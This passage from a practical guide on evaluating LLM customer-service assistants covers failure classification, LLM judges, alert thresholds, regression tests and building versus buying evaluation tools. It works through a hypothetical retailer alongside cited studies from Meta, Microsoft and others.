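Finally, they recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. This makes causes much easier to trace, but a team can miss two changes that work only together. Suppose the retailer's assistant confuses old and new policies. The team adds dates to the retrieved documents and sees no improvement, because nothing in the prompt tells the assistant to use them. It then removes the dates and adds an instruction to prefer the newest document. That fails too, because without dates the assistant can't identify the newest document. The team would discard both changes, even though together they would have fixed the problem. When two changes might depend on each other, the team should test the assistant with neither, with each alone, and with both.

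### Assigning each failure to somebody who can fix it

Meta's system, as Luo and Gao describe it, separates the agent's failures from gaps in the merchant's information, because Meta can improve the agent but can only ask the merchant for a missing fact. It assigns each conversation to one of seven end states. Two are for customer problems that were fully or partly solved. Two are for conversations that were invalid, such as spam, or unfinished, but that the agent handled well. The other three are for a failure by the agent, missing information, or both.

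Separate judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent invented a fact, followed the merchant's procedure or lacked information. To detect missing information, the system first lists what the customer asked for, then checks each request. Fixed rules combine the verdicts into one of the seven end states. Engineers can still read the individual verdicts to see whether a failure involved an invented fact or a wrong action.

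Suppose the retailer classifies 1,000 conversations this way and finds 200 failures. The assistant alone caused 120, a gap in the policy alone caused 50, and both contributed to 30. In one of those 30, a customer asked about returning a gift card, the policy didn't mention gift cards, and the assistant invented a rule instead of saying that it didn't have an answer.

Meta reports two rates, the share of conversations without an agent failure and the share without an information gap. For the retailer, these would be 85% and 92%. If nothing else changed, filling every gap in the policy would still leave 150 conversations that fail because of the assistant, while correcting every mistake by the assistant would leave 80 that fail because of the policy. The retailer can now give the policy's author and the engineers separate lists of the conversations each can fix.

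Luo and Gao say the accuracy of this classification is the hardest part of their system to measure. In the first audit, the judges' net detection rate was about 0.30 for missing information and about zero for agent failures. A team acting on those verdicts would have sent many problems to the wrong people. The retailer should have a sample of the classifications checked by someone who is responsible for neither the assistant nor the policy, since each group has a reason to blame the other.

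### The smallest workable toolkit

A small team can start with six things, in this order, because most of them depend on the ones before.

1. **A failure log.** Each row identifies a conversation and records what went wrong, the version of the assistant, the likely cause, who will fix it, and what happened after the fix. A spreadsheet is good enough if the whole team can open it and one named person looks after it.
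2. **Labelled cases.** The log supplies failures, and the team adds good conversations so that it can also detect false alarms. At $3 a verdict, having two experts label 200 cases costs $1,200.
3. **Code-based checks.** The retailer starts with payments, because those mistakes are expensive and code can check every conversation.
4. **One tested judge.** The retailer chooses the returns policy, its most common kind of failure, and measures the judge's error rates on the labelled cases before using it.
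5. **A weekly random sample read by people.** Fifty conversations take a little over four hours and cost $150. The readers find failures for which the team has no check yet.
6. **A written action for each threshold.** The team agrees on these before it sees the results, and names the person who will act.

The retailer's thresholds might look like this:

| Result | Threshold | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
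| Promised refund not recorded | One case | Pay the customer and find the cause that day | Engineer on duty |
| Test case that used to pass | Fails in at least three of five reruns | Hold the release until somebody explains the failure | Author of the change |
| Judge's weekly check of 1,000 answers about returns | Flags four percentage points more than usual | Read 50 flagged answers and sort them by cause | Head of support |
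| Weekly sample of 50 | 17 or more failures | Stop releases and review recent changes | Product manager |
| Question that the policy doesn't cover | Three customers in a month | Write the missing rule | Author of the policy |

The thresholds should allow for chance. If the true failure rate is 20%, a weekly sample of 50 contains ten failures on average and reaches the threshold of 17 only about 1.4% of the time, so the retailer should expect less than one false alarm a year. If the rate doubled to 40%, the first week's sample would have an 84% chance of reaching the threshold, compared with about 10% if the rate rose only to 25%. To notice smaller changes, the team can combine 13 weeks of samples, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points.

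The judge's threshold also needs interpretation, because with a net detection rate of 0.70, a four-point rise in flagged answers corresponds to a real rise of nearly six points.

With these rules, the researcher at the case management company would have had an answer. For example, a team could agree that if groundedness falls below 0.7, two people will read 40 unsupported answers within a week and report the causes. The team can make this plan before anyone knows which repair will be needed, and agreeing to act on the threshold matters more than its exact value.

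### Why old tests are worth keeping

Editing a prompt to fix one problem can easily cause another, as the full results of Commey's experiment illustrate. Commey ran two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on a desktop computer and tested each model with each version of the prompt on 30 cases of each of the three tasks. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check.

| Prompt | Extraction, Llama / Qwen | Documents, Llama / Qwen | Instructions, Llama / Qwen |
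|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 4 | 19 / 26 | 20 / 20 |
| Short general introduction added | 0 / 4 | 19 / 24 | 20 / 20 |
| Generic rules added to the user's prompt | 2 / 22 | 22 / 9 | 20 / 17 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 28 / 30 | 16 / 16 | 24 / 19 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task | 29 / 25 | 16 / 21 | 24 / 23 |

The generic rules that sharply cut Qwen's document score also raised its extraction score from 4 to 22. A developer who tested only extraction would have released the change with confidence. With Llama, the same rules slightly raised the document score, so a team can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with another. Even the guidance Commey wrote to avoid conflicts lowered both models' document scores.

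Some of these differences could be due to chance. Llama fell by only three cases, from 19 to 16. Even if the new prompt broke three cases and fixed none, a split that uneven would occur one time in four when the prompts were equally good. Chance can't plausibly explain Qwen's fall from 26 to 9.

The experiment has other limits, so it doesn't establish that generic advice usually harms a prompt. Commey designed the prompts, tasks and checks, used many cases generated from templates, and ran each case once. Larger models may be less sensitive to such prompt changes. The document checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so a true answer could have failed.

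The tests can also change. In an earlier run, Llama passed all 20 extraction cases with the original prompt and 18 with an improved one. The later set was built on those same 20 cases, yet Llama passed none with the original prompt and 28 of 30 with the full improved one. The most likely reason is that the later run applied a stricter rule, under which any text around the extracted data counts as a failure. A team that had saved only the percentages could not have known why the results reversed.

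The retailer can start with 30 old cases that the current assistant passes. If an edit breaks one in ten cases like these, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will break. If it breaks one in a hundred, the chance is only 26%, so the team needs more cases to catch rare but serious failures. It should also rerun any case that fails. If each of the 30 cases passes 95% of the time, at least one will fail by chance in 79% of runs of the full set, even without an edit.

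Cases with several turns need a simulated customer. At Meta, this customer must raise every request in the original conversation and add none. It may answer the agent only with facts recorded for that customer, and otherwise must say it doesn't know. Luo and Gao set these rules because a simulator that changes the task can make an unchanged agent seem better or worse. They test the simulator separately before using it to test an agent.

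### Keeping the toolkit reliable

The team should save each result with the versions of everything that produced it: the assistant, the criteria, the judge's prompt and model, the labels and the returns policy. Meta also keeps versions of its rules for combining verdicts, because applying the rules in a different order can change the reported failure rate for the same conversations.

When the retailer replaces a judge, it can run the old and new judges on the same 1,000 conversations for $100 and mark the difference in their results on its chart, so that nobody mistakes it for a change in the assistant. It then needs to measure the new judge's error rates against the labels.

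If the labels are still valid, retesting the judge on the 200 labelled cases costs only $10, so the retailer could do it every week as well as after every known change. Weekly tests would reveal a change in the judge's model that the provider had not announced. Nahar and colleagues report that 29.6% of respondents at Microsoft had adopted scheduled offline evaluations.

The weekly sample can reveal changes in customers or products that fixed cases can't. At a 20% failure rate, 13 weeks of reading produce about 130 new failures. If a judge of overall failure also grades those conversations, the team can estimate the judge's true-positive rate to within about six percentage points without extra labelling.

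Human reviewers need checking too. Every two weeks, Meta tests its reviewers on cases with settled labels, and it has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on the results. It also slips such cases into their normal work unannounced, but these checks can stop working. After several months of improvement, the judges' and reviewers' scores levelled off, and the reviewers' labels then matched the audit every time. Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not that the reviewers were perfect. If the retailer's two experts suddenly agree on everything, the retailer should check whether they are still working independently.

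Changing the product's model can require changes throughout the toolkit. Pan and colleagues describe teams whose prompts and evaluations were fitted so closely to one model's behaviour that the teams kept that model running alongside newer ones. After changing models, a team should read some of the new failures before attributing them to the model, because an old check may be rejecting a good answer in a form it wasn't written to handle.

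The team should eventually delete tests that no longer find anything, but a long run of passes isn't enough reason to delete one. A check for refunds larger than the purchase price may pass for years and still prevent an expensive mistake. To check whether a test still works, the team can put the relevant fault back into a test copy of the assistant. If the test catches the fault, the team can keep it and run it less often; otherwise, they need to repair or remove it.

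The team can delete duplicates and tests of withdrawn policies immediately. Running 600 cases three times each at five cents a run costs $90. If 400 have become routine, moving those to a weekly run cuts the cost of testing each change to $30. The team should also add new cases regularly and keep some out of prompt development. Otherwise, the assistant may perform better on familiar cases than with customers.

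### Building or buying

Teams often build their own agents, but this is weak evidence about whether they should build their own evaluation tools. In 17 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, the team had written its own agent software instead of using an outside framework. The teams wanted to connect it to their own systems, keep it simple or comply with security rules. In the accompanying survey, however, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework.

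*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) lists free and commercial evaluation tools, including DeepEval, Inspect, Phoenix and Galileo, and notes that platforms for building agents increasingly include evaluation features. Vendors describe their tools as time-saving, but a buyer should treat these claims as advertising until it has tried the tool on its own conversations.

The Microsoft study offers some independent evidence of where such tools fall short. One participant said there were "plenty of great tools" for evaluating a single call to a language model. But his product also ran a program on the customer's side and fed the results into later prompts, and no available tool covered the whole process. Microsoft's infrastructure team built one, and Nahar and colleagues found that 39.4% of respondents had adopted it. A product team that relies on an internal platform still depends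 on others for repairs, as it would with a bought one.

Building a toolkit has become easier because coding agents can write much of the software. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) concludes that general-purpose coding agents can build evaluations but lack specialised knowledge of how to evaluate. It adds that even human experts find it hard to judge whether an evaluation is good. A coding agent could write the retailer's dashboard in an afternoon, but the head of support would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

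Upkeep can cost more than building. Suppose an engineer costs $80 an hour, needs three weeks to build the retailer's toolkit and spends four hours a week maintaining it. Building it costs $9,600, and the first year of maintenance costs about $16,600. Even if a coding agent cut the building time to three days, the upkeep might stay the same. Free tools also need upkeep. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), a paper about a shared collection of tests for Inspect, acknowledges four maintainers and technical project managers and a fifth person who oversaw operations. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the work.

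Yan argues that buying or building another tool won't save a product if its team doesn't regularly read and label output. Yan's post also promotes an evaluation course that two friends teach, but the argument is sound, because no tool comes with the retailer's refund exceptions, and none can decide what the company owes its customers.

The retailer could reasonably buy the software for storing and displaying conversations, and write its own criteria, labels and payment checks. It should keep these in files that other software can read, so it can change suppliers without losing them. Before signing a contract, it can load 50 labelled conversations into the tool and check whether staff find the known faults faster than they do in their spreadsheet. During this trial, it should also check whether the tool can read payment records, keep the judge's model fixed and export every label with its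 history.
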